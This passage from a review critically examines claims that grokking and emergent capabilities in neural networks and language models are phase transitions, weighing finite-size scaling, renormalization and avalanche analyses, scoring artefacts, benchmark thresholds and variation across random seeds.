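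It is also unclear whether the fraction of the table, f, is the right control parameter. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that the critical fraction falls as the modulus p grows. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained on 30% of the table failed to reach near-perfect accuracy at modulus 61 but exceeded 99% at six larger moduli, on all three seeds. The theory in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) may explain this pattern. A network whose weights stay close to their starting values needs a constant fraction of the table, but one whose weights move further can generalize from much less. If the critical fraction tends to zero, curves plotted against f cannot share a crossing in the limit of large p. These studies used different networks, so they do not directly contradict the result of Bi and colleagues, but testing a wider range of primes would settle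 the question.

### Renormalization on a chain of neurons

Physicists can also calculate exponents by renormalization. They merge neighbouring arrows into blocks, work out the couplings between blocks (how strongly they affect one another), and repeat. At a continuous transition a magnet looks the same at every scale, so its couplings don't change from one step to the next. The rate at which small deviations from these couplings grow gives the exponents.

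Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, applied this method to grokking. They trained 30 networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, on half of the addition table modulo 97. Their order parameter was the weight norm, the sum of the squares of all the weights. They treated the training epoch (one pass through the training data) as an inverse temperature and weight decay as an external field.

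Hidden neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues had to arrange them in a chain. They defined the coupling between two neurons as the second derivative of the loss with respect to the two neurons' squared weights. They used a standard method from graph theory to order the neurons so that strongly coupled ones were close together. Merging adjacent pairs turned 500 neurons into 250 blocks. They described each chain by two numbers, the average coupling between nearest neighbours and the average coupling between second neighbours, and fitted a linear map from the values before merging to the values after.

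The two growth rates of this map give five exponents, which Chen and colleagues compared with direct measurements:

| Exponent | What it describes | Direct | From the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Growth of the loss variance before the jump | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| β | Change in weight norm after the jump | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| γ | Fall in weight-norm variance after the jump | 0.480 | 0.438 |
| ν | Sharpening with the modulus | 1.400 | 1.444 |
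| δ | Response of the weight norm to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 |

The two columns differ by only 1% to 10%, but both are based on little data. Chen and colleagues place the transition at epoch 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, whereas the variance of the weight norm peaks at epoch 118. Different quantities can peak at different points in a finite system, but the gap should close as the system grows. Checking this would require repeating the measurement at several moduli.

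The value of γ depends strongly on the choice of epoch 145 as the centre. Chen and colleagues fitted the fall in variance between epochs 153 and 171, which are 8 and 26 epochs past that centre. Over that range the fitted variance falls by a factor of about 1.8. If they had measured distance from the variance peak at epoch 118, the same fall would have given a γ of about 1.4 instead of 0.48. The fits for α and β also cover only about a threefold range of distance and less than a twofold change in the measured quantity. Many smooth curves look like a power law over such a short range.

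The map between chains has similar problems. It draws on 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but most of the weight in the fit falls on the central one. The two nearest epochs get a weight of 0.21 each, and the nearest values of weight decay get 0.05. The fit therefore effectively uses two or three points to determine three numbers for each of the two output couplings. The two growth rates came out as +1.57 and −1.62. A negative rate means that deviations change sign at every step. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative sign to having reduced the chain to two numbers, and they use the rate's absolute value, so the five predicted exponents come from two numbers of almost the same size.

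The chain is not much like a magnet with short-range forces, because the nearest neurons are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest. Coupling does not decline with distance when the same neurons are ordered randomly, but the ordering method is designed to put strongly coupled neurons together, so some decline was likely in any case. A better control would apply the same method to shuffled couplings.

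The direct estimate of ν is more interesting because it comes from actually changing the system's size. Chen and colleagues trained 350 networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, across seven values of the modulus p, and recorded the epoch at which each network reached 50% test accuracy. The standard deviation of this epoch, divided by its mean, fell roughly as p^(−0.71), so doubling the modulus made it about 1.6 times smaller. Averaging alone could explain this decline. If the timing depends on many independent contributions, its relative spread falls as 1/√p when there are about p of them and as 1/p when there are about p². The measured exponent lies between these two cases.

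The average accuracy curves are harder to explain that way. When Chen and colleagues stretched the time axis according to the modulus, these curves collapsed best at a ν of 1.50. In the main experiment, all 30 runs reached 99% accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so most of the width of an average curve comes from the rise within each run rather than differences in timing between runs. The rise therefore seems to take a smaller share of the training time at larger moduli. This is good evidence that the rise sharpens over the range tested, but it sharpens in training time, which is a weak substitute for temperature.

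### Avalanches in the gradients

Another approach uses the size of the network. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) fed the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes with each parameter, into a model of earthquakes. Wang connected the parameters by an artificial graph. Any parameter whose gradient was among the largest 10% passed 30% of it to its neighbours, which could push them over the threshold in turn. The number of such events is the size of the avalanche. Wang fitted the size of the largest avalanche to N^D, where N is the number of parameters, and tracked how the exponent D changed during training.

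The networks had between 81 and 2,001 parameters and learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. D was 0.90 ± 0.02 before the jump in accuracy and 1.20 ± 0.02 after it. With random gradients, D was 0.99. XOR has only four input patterns, and the networks trained on all of them, which left no unseen inputs to test generalization. The jump was therefore abrupt ordinary learning rather than grokking in the usual sense.

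Wang's second paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), covers real grokking. Transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters were trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 59, and D fell from 1.12 ± 0.02 to 0.92 ± 0.02. D crosses 1 in opposite directions in the two systems, which Wang takes as a sign that a shared critical state attracts both. A simpler explanation is that D starts near 1 and changes by a modest amount that depends on the task.

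D should be near 1 because the threshold always selects the top 10% of gradients, which makes the number of parameters that start an avalanche proportional to N. The departures from 1 are small. Over the 17-fold range of transformer sizes, a D of 1.12 means that the largest avalanche grows about 40% more than N does, and a D of 0.92 means that it grows about 20% less. The artificial graph is also unrelated to how the parameters interact in the network. The avalanches may therefore mostly reflect how unequal the gradients are, which would naturally change when a network finishes learning.

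The crossing in the transformers appears only after Wang shifts each run so that its jump comes at time zero. In ordinary training time, D never crosses 1, because the jumps occur anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000. Aligning the runs is reasonable, but it means the crossing was not found independently of the jump. Wang also reports that D can be used 100 to 200 epochs in advance to separate runs that will grok from runs that won't. However, the two groups contain different mixtures of widths, and D is a slope across widths, so the mixture alone could produce some of the difference in D.

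### Dropout, with the amount of data as size

In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) looked for a transition as a network loses neurons. They used dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons each time the network runs, and set separate dropout rates for training and testing. The networks learned to recognize handwritten digits. The size variable was the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000, and each result is an average over 20 training runs.

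They distinguish three phases by whether more data helps. In the "eumentia" phase, at low dropout, the test loss falls as a power of the number of images. In the "dementia" phase, the network trains well but loses so many neurons during testing that more training data increases the loss. In the "amentia" phase, heavy dropout during training prevents learning, and the amount of data makes little difference.

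With 10% dropout in training, the loss curves for different amounts of data cross at a testing dropout of about 60%. Pan and colleagues compared two formulas for how the change sharpens around this point. In an ordinary continuous transition, the loss depends on (q − q_c)N^(1/ν), where N is the number of images, q is the testing dropout and q_c is its critical value. The other formula describes a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, which physicists first described in thin magnetic films and similar two-dimensional systems. Its correlation length grows so fast near the critical point that the transition's width shrinks only as a power of ln N, so the loss depends on (q − q_c)(ln N)^(1/σ), with σ = 1/2 in the standard theory.

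Pan and colleagues favour the BKT form and say that it fits better on average. Their own numbers hardly support that. A good fit should give a mismatch near 1 on their scale:

| Dropout in training | Mismatch, BKT form | Mismatch, ordinary form |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 20% | 115 | 114 |
| 30% | 184 | 185 |
| 40% | 106 | 106 |
| 50% | 188 | 181 |

The ordinary form fits very slightly better on average across these five rates, but both forms fit far worse than the error bars allow. The two would have been hard to tell apart with these data because, at 10% dropout, where the best fits were σ = 0.8 and ν = 8.1, both predict that the width shrinks by about 20% over the sixfold range of data.

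Such a crossing also has a simpler explanation. Suppose the loss is A·N^a, where A is nearly constant and the exponent *a* rises smoothly from negative to positive as dropout increases. At the dropout rate q_c, where *a* is zero, the amount of data has no effect, so all the curves cross. Close to that point, *a* is proportional to q − q_c, and the loss depends only on (q − q_c) ln N. This is the BKT form with σ = 1, and the fitted values of σ were between 0.8 and 1.1. The data collapse may therefore show only that the loss follows power laws whose exponent passes through zero.

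If those power laws continued forever, the loss would tend to zero on one side of q_c and to infinity on the other, which is a sharp change in the limit of infinite data. But a network of fixed width cannot keep improving forever. Pan and colleagues also could not locate a critical point from accuracy, because it dropped too gradually.

### Disagreement about the kind of transition

The experiments differ in almost every choice that a finite-size test requires:

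| Study | Size variable | Control parameter | Order parameter | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Modulus, 53 to 397 | Fraction of the table used in training | Log ratio of activation variances | Transition of unknown order |
| Chen and colleagues | Modulus, and neurons on a chain | Epoch and weight decay | Weight norm | Exponents of a continuous transition |
| Wang, XOR | Parameters, 81 to 2,001 | Epoch | Avalanche exponent D | Critical, with D rising through 1 |
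| Wang, addition | Parameters, 6,635 to 115,003 | Epoch relative to the jump | Avalanche exponent D | Critical, with D falling through 1 |
| Pan and colleagues | Training images, 10,000 to 60,000 | Dropout rate | Test loss | Continuous, similar to BKT |

Some of the conflict over grokking is only apparent, because the change in the final state as data increases may differ in kind from the change during a single run. But theory adds a real disagreement. The mean-field theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts a first-order transition. The more recent *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) also predicts one, and proposes that a network gets trapped in a metastable state and groks when training noise pushes it over a barrier.

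Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a linear network with 170 parameters that had two features to learn. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a state that contained only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then switched abruptly. The logarithm of the waiting time rose in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the theory of escape over a barrier predicts. This shows that trapping can produce a long delay, but not that ordinary grokking involves trapping, because the network was trapped only when they started it in the one-feature state.

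The runs by Chen and colleagues are evidence against that explanation in their setting. If escape were random, waiting times should vary by about as much as their average, as they do in a magnet, but all 30 networks reached 99% accuracy within 12 epochs of one another. Chen and colleagues also computed every update from the whole training set, so no noise from random batches could push a network over a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms, and they mention a rival account in which there is no barrier and the delay resembles the slow relaxation of glass.

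Experiments need many seeds whichever account is right. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks with about 12,000 parameters and found that, for a sixth of the seeds near the threshold, rounding differences too small to matter in ordinary arithmetic determined whether the network grokked. The overall rate of grokking hardly changed. With three or four seeds per setting, researchers could easily mistake such accidents for an effect of size.

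### Why these are not tests of model scale

A capability curve tracks performance on a fixed task as the network grows. Bi and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the task, so their results don't show whether a jump gets steeper in larger models. Chen and colleagues likewise kept 500 hidden neurons while varying the modulus, and Pan and colleagues varied only the data in their scaling fits.

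Wang varied the number of parameters, but only to see how avalanches grow with it. The main analysis includes only transformers that grokked, so every network in it reached 99% accuracy and a plot of accuracy against size would be flat. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) compares models of different sizes more directly. It reports a continuous transition in the pattern of correlations between neurons early in training, but this transition gradually fades in larger models, whereas a true phase transition should become sharper.

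In a very simple case, theorists can treat a network's own size as the system size. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, studied a linear network that learns a teacher's weights from a random start. One training step adds a little of the teacher's pattern to a matrix of random weights. If the step size ε is too small, the pattern is lost in the randomness. Above a critical value, one direction stands out from the rest. In the limit of large matrices, the critical step size satisfies

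ε/(1 − ε) = σ r^(1/4),

where σ sets the size of the initial weights and r is the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions. For a square matrix with σ = 1, ε is exactly one half. Park and colleagues derived this threshold from the theory of large random matrices, so an experimenter could check whether the change sharpens around it as the matrices grow. The size is the network's own and the control parameter is independent of it, but the transition concerns a setting of the training algorithm and not an ability that appears with scale.

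For grokking, the corresponding experiment would fix the modulus and train networks of several widths, each on a range of fractions of the table. The closest result so far comes from Pan and colleagues, who repeated their dropout experiment with layers of 100, 150 and 200 neurons. The boundary between networks that learn and networks that cannot became sharper as the layers got wider, but three widths within a twofold range are too few to tell whether it would keep sharpening.

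## Capability curves across language models of different sizes

No published capability curve for a family of language models passes the tests physicists use for phase transitions. Much of the research is instead about whether the jumps in these curves come from the models or from how researchers score the answers.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that apparent jumps in capability come mostly from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task takes ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. Doubling a model's success rate per step from 30% to 60% raises its score only from practically zero to 0.6%. At 80% per step it solves about 11% of the problems, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Steady improvement per step therefore produces a score that stays nearly flat for a long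 stretch and then appears to jump.

The paper gives a second cause, too few test problems. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 will score zero on a test of 100 problems about nine times in ten, so a small ability can look like none.

To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped as the models got larger. The improvement looked smooth when they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. With more test problems, even the smallest models got more answers fully right than chance would predict. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected if errors in different digits are nearly independent.

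However, only four models of this family were open to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a sharp rise between those two sizes could be missed whichever metric is used.

This explanation also doesn't fully remove the jump in GPT-3's original results on three-digit addition. If the three digits of an answer are treated as independent, the published scores imply a success rate per digit of about 11% at 125 million parameters, 20% at 2.7 billion, 21% at 6.7 billion, 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. These rates make the small models' progress visible, but the rate still doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, after rising only about one percentage point between 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

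Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported jumps. They used an "emergence score", which divides the total range of a curve by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a separate list that a researcher labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. One gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct, and the other only if the answer matches the target exactly.

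The 92% figure is suggestive, but it needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. The emergence score also depends on which model sizes a developer trained, because a gradual rise looks like one large step if it falls in a gap between sizes.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" directly changed the metric for LaMDA, a family of Google models. Jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. The paper also deliberately produced jumps in small image networks. One type of network compressed and reconstructed pictures, and its error fell smoothly as the network grew. Counting the pictures with an error below a cutoff produced a jump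 instead. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some reported jumps appear to be artefacts, but it doesn't rule out real ones in language models. It also warns that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few might show jumps by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, although its own figures multiply to about 90,000.

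### Jumps that survive other scores

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think this work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reply is that the arithmetic is right but the word "mirage" is wrong. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, are like the hurdle because they require getting several steps right at once. For such tasks, an all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, even if it hides gradual progress.

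A stronger reply is that some jumps remain under continuous scores, as Du and three colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, after which the scores climbed gradually. These four were two exam collections, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K and its Chinese translation.

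On the two exam collections, they also measured the probability the model gave the correct option, which stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so any improvement down to 0.75 only reflects less misplaced confidence.

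The same objection applies to the LaMDA results. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than giving every option equal probability on the four tasks where the jump had supposedly disappeared. Other continuous scores can mislead in the same way. A model that has learned what answers generally look like may give the right answer a higher probability while raising the probability of wrong answers just as much. A score that compares right answers with wrong ones is more informative.

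Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, improved from the start, which is evidence against the idea that the models had to learn the exam format before they could show their knowledge. The shared threshold is also hard to explain by scoring alone, since MMLU needs a single choice and GSM8K needs several correct steps in a row. Du and colleagues think task difficulty explains why scores on some tests improve from the start and scores on others improve only past a threshold.

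These curves stay at zero up to a point and then climb gradually, like the magnetization of a magnet cooled through a continuous transition. But they do not get steeper in larger models, whereas at a transition they would. The climb also spans a wide range of model sizes. Sun and Haghighat cite a measured exponent of about 0.076 for the fall in overall loss with parameters, so reducing the loss by 10% takes about four times as many parameters.

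The threshold is hard to check on other models. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer. The largest model in Pythia, an open series with saved copies from throughout training, never gets above chance on MMLU or GSM8K. Meta's LLaMA models do better on both, but Meta did not release copies from partway through training.

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) groups test questions by difficulty. As models grow, accuracy on hard questions first falls and then rises, while accuracy on easy questions rises, falls and then rises again. For example, if accuracy drops from 60% to 50% on easy questions and climbs from 20% to 30% on an equal number of hard ones, the average stays at 40%. The average rises sharply once accuracy on easy questions starts to improve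 again. This rise doesn't require a phase transition, and the flat score before it is poor evidence that nothing is changing in the models.

More recent work has mostly found that both sides are partly right. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and concludes that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. It also cites evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokens, as long as the training data stay the same.

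Capability curves depend heavily on the training data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes accuracy as a simple function of training compute, but finds that the fit is reliable only above an amount of compute that differs between tasks. When the training text came only from C4, a collection of web pages, models still improved on general questions but fell back toward chance on code and mathematics. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup can change the form of the curve. Some apparent thresholds in model size may therefore be thresholds in how much relevant text the models were trained on, as in the experiments with invented biographies.

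### How longer tasks could separate the two readings

If independent errors explain the jumps, lengthening the task should change the curve in a predictable way. Suppose the error rate per step, ε, falls with model size N as cN^(−a). As with the digits of a long answer, the rise from 10% to 90% then takes a factor of about 22^(1/a) in N for any number of steps *k*, because ε has to fall from about 2.30/k to 0.105/k. A longer task only moves the rise to models that are larger by a factor of k^(1/a). *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) also derives this shift for answers with *k* separate fields.

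Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write that longer chains of steps produce sharper apparent thresholds. That is true on a plot against the success rate per step. On a logarithmic plot against model size, it is true only for short chains. Suppose, for example, that the odds of getting one step right grow in proportion to N, so that ε eventually falls as 1/N:

| Steps | Model size at 50% accuracy (one step = 1) | Growth in model size from 10% to 90% |
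|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81-fold |
| 3 | 3.8 | 32-fold |
| 10 | 14 | 24-fold |
| 30 | 43 | 23-fold |

The rise narrows at first and then levels off at a 22-fold range of model sizes, as a crossover does. At a true transition in task length, that factor would keep shrinking toward 1 around a fixed model size. If its logarithm shrank as 1/√k for tasks of k steps, as the width of the Ising magnet's transition does with the number of arrows, a rise that spanned an 81-fold range for one step would span a ninefold range for four steps and a threefold range for sixteen.

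A third possibility is that larger models acquire one general procedure, such as carrying in addition, that makes every step nearly perfect. Accuracy on tasks of all lengths should then jump at about the same model size, because the error per step drops steeply there. Zhao also separates the formation of a new mechanism from finite-size transitions and from jumps created by the metric.

An experimenter would therefore first need to check that the error per step follows a power law in N. If it fell exponentially instead, independent steps could look like a transition. The rise would span a factor of about 3.1 in model size for ten-step tasks and 1.5 for thousand-step tasks. This narrowing is much slower than in the Ising magnet, but the difference might not be visible over a short range of task lengths.

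The formula also implies that all-or-nothing scoring can hide the early part of a fast improvement but can't make a slow one look fast. If the error per digit fell as slowly as overall loss does, with an exponent of 0.076, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% would take a model more than 10^17 times larger. Results from GPT-3's two largest models suggest that three-digit addition needs only a roughly 20-fold increase in size, which requires an exponent of about 1. The error on this task must therefore have fallen far faster than the loss on text in general, and the argument about metrics does not explain why.

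Nobody seems to have run the full test on language models. Alpay and Alakkad came closest, asking a panel of current models for answers with several fields. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly. On answers with one field, the exact-match score also rose gradually. This fits the account based on independent errors, but with only one successful system, we cannot tell how wide the rise is or how its width changes with the number of fields.

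### A Korean benchmark with a known number of steps

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, came closer to observing the steps themselves. They wrote programs that generate questions about Korean culture with numbered solution steps. One set of 50 questions asks for dates and requires five steps, such as recalling when a holiday falls and converting the result to the lunar calendar. The other 50 questions ask for a person's zodiac sign and require up to seven steps. They tested 20 models and had GPT-4o judge the answers and identify the step where each wrong answer first failed.

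On the plot, models score almost nothing below about 2 × 10^25 training operations and much better above that. OpenAI's o1 had the highest average score, at 45%, followed by GPT-4o at 30%. EXAONE 3.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 1%.

Son and colleagues then drew straight lines through the weaker models' accuracy at each step and extended them to the five best models. The lines predicted accuracy well at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. Since the last step of a zodiac question is a simple division, they suggest that errors accumulate across the steps and that no new ability appears.

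But accumulated errors would not produce quite this pattern. If a step counts as correct only when every earlier step is also correct, accuracy should become harder to predict gradually. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would be correct 53% of the time after six steps and 48% after seven, so a method that predicts accuracy at the sixth step should nearly work at the seventh. If each step is scored separately, a failure at the last step is a jump in that step alone, which accumulation can't explain. A simpler possibility is that almost all the weaker models scored zero at the last step, which left no slope to extend. Son and colleagues expect that dividing the task into smaller steps would give straight lines throughout, but they did not test this.

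The threshold is doubtful. The paper estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and it places the jump between EXAONE 3.5 and the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which it says was trained on three times as many tokens. By that formula, the two models differ in compute by a factor of only 1.3. Alibaba reported about 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, which puts the 14-billion-parameter model near 1.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the stated threshold. Even the 72-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%, comes to only about 8 × 10^24, which is also below the threshold.

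DeepSeek-V3, which scored 23%, can fall on either side of the threshold depending on which parameters are counted. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations if all the parameters count and 3 × 10^24 if only the active ones do.

The test also has only 100 problems, so a model that can solve 2% of such problems has about a 13% chance of solving none of them. The weaker models' near-zero scores are therefore compatible with a slow rise that a larger test would reveal, which is the second effect that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

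### Direct claims of a transition in model size

Many papers on language models use the term "phase transition" without claiming one in the physicist's sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, uses it for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) calls its observations consistent with a phase transition but adds that it covers too few models to decide.

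*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes a firmer claim from even fewer model sizes. Anderson compared the activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, while they reasoned in writing about law, science, code and mathematics. For each subject, Anderson counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation. For law, the count fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, a change Anderson calls crystallization. It hardly changed for science (237 and 235) and stayed at 501 for mathematics.

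Two model sizes can show a difference but not a threshold, because a straight line fits two points as well as a step does. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size is not the only difference between them. Three of the four measurements for law and mathematics are 501, which may mean the method had reached a ceiling.

Sun and Haghighat's claim of a transition near 7 billion parameters comes from six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion. They treat each token in a text as an arrow in a magnet whose arrows can point in any of many directions, which physicists call the O(N) model. They gave the models prompts from Wikipedia and let them write 1,024 tokens at various sampling temperatures. The sampling temperature is a setting that makes the choice of each next token more or less random. From the result they calculated an "energy", which is low when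 the vectors that represent the tokens point in similar directions. (The reported energies are negative, so the calculation must include a minus sign that the printed formula lacks.)

At a sampling temperature of about 1.2, models of every size began to produce nonsense, and the energy reached about the same maximum. At higher temperatures, the energy fell in the three smaller models but stayed high in the three larger ones. Sun and Haghighat take this to mean that only the larger models recognize nonsense, and they call the change a phase transition of a phase transition.

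This analysis uses no task scores, so it does not show that a capability appears at 7 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models also change in design at this size. The three smallest use the same table of vectors for reading and producing tokens, while those from 7 billion parameters upward use two separate tables. Because the energy depends on token vectors, this difference might explain the result by itself. Sun and Haghighat found the same threshold in Qwen models trained further on mathematics or code. More training would probably make a real ability appear in smaller models, but it would not change which sizes have separate tables.

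*Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) proposes a general law for such jumps. It models each capability as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a threshold T_K and a sharpness γ_K. The paper reports that this form was better in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 capabilities. After rescaling, curves from different architectures fell on a single curve that explained 94% of the variance.

A good sigmoid fit is weak evidence of a transition. Any score that starts at chance and cannot exceed 100% has to flatten at both ends, which a power law cannot do. Even the independent arrows in the toy magnet, which have no transition, produce a sigmoid.

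How much the collapse shows depends on how many parameters are fitted separately for each curve. Every sigmoid has the form S(γ(x − T)), with the same function S. If each curve has its own T and γ, plotting the score against γ(x − T) therefore puts all the sigmoids on one curve. A capability that rises over a threefold range of model sizes would coincide with one that rises over an 81-fold range. The collapse would then show only that each curve looks like a sigmoid.

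In the Ising magnet, by contrast, all system sizes share the same T_c, ν and γ, so the curves can fail to collapse. The subscripts in T_K and γ_K suggest a separate pair for each capability, which would allow up to 24 adjustable numbers for 12 capabilities. For the collapse to be informative, the threshold and sharpness would have to be calculated from separate measurements before the curves are plotted.

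*Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports that the complexity of the data explains 89% of the variation in the threshold, and that training dynamics explain 76% of the variation in the sharpness. If these relations hold for new capabilities, they would be useful for forecasting. But if sharpness depends on the details of training and not on model size, that would point to a crossover.

### What released models cannot supply

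Better statistics would help with some of these problems, but others come from the models themselves. Researchers outside the large companies mostly study models that developers released for other purposes, and comparing those models is a poor substitute for running an experiment.

Most model families contain too few sizes to show how sharply a capability rises. Neighbouring Qwen2.5 models differ in size by a factor of two or three, so three or four of them would fall within a rise that spans a tenfold increase in size, but there might be none within a rise that spans a doubling. The gaps are wider in Llama 3.1, which comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, separated by factors of about nine and six.

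Developers also usually release only one training run per model size, so nobody can calculate a susceptibility, Binder cumulant or histogram across seeds. Checkpoints from one run can't replace runs with different seeds, because each checkpoint develops from the one before.

Researchers can get more points on a capability curve by combining model families, but the families differ in more than size. Training text, tokens, design and later training on instructions differ between developers, and often between releases from the same developer. In Son and colleagues' comparison of EXAONE with Qwen, the model with less than half the parameters does better. The best model on their benchmark, o1, also uses extra computation to reason before it answers, which training compute does not include.

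Training compute, the horizontal axis of a capability curve, is uncertain for the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed it for GPT-4o, o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders have to estimate it. An error of a factor of three in these estimates is as wide as a narrow jump, so it can create an apparent jump by placing two models too close together or hide a real one by placing them too far apart.

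Finally, even in a perfect curve, the number of parameters would be both the system size and the control parameter. The experiments with invented biographies separated the two by varying the share of relevant text at each of two model sizes. Nobody has published an experiment that varies the two separately for a capability like arithmetic or multi-step reasoning in ordinary language models.

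## Repeated training runs at the same size

Training only one model at each size mixes the effect of scale with chance differences between runs. It also leaves no way to measure fluctuations, which most of the physicist's tests require. Using the same random seed for every model does not remove the chance differences, because one seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes.

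Single runs can easily mislead. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, early runs suggested that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking, but a comparison over 100 seeds showed no detectable change in the success rate.

Physicists have a similar problem with magnets that contain random impurities, because the impurities are arranged differently in each sample. Far from a transition, a large sample behaves like an average over many independent regions, so one sample can represent the others. This can fail at a critical point, as *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling* (Wiseman and Domany, 1998) showed for an Ising magnet with missing atoms. At the critical temperature, the relative spread between samples approached a constant as the samples grew, so even a very large sample did not represent the others. Each sample also had its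 own transition temperature, and these temperatures varied less among larger samples.

One training run of a language model can represent others of the same size fairly well on average benchmark scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the open Pythia series to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. On individual questions, however, agreement between two runs of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

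*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five runs at each of these sizes. Late in training, runs of the larger models grew more alike, while runs of the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had started. On rare tokens, the runs ended less alike than before training. A stable average can therefore hide large differences between runs in specific abilities, and the spread between seeds can change with model size without any transition.

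### Scores in two clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size on one of two tasks. For counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size. These networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. For addition, they used 200 seeds per size, and the networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40. They varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately.

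At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high, so curves drawn from one run per size could look very different. On the counting task, one seed gave an abrupt jump and another gave an almost steady rise with the same data and settings.

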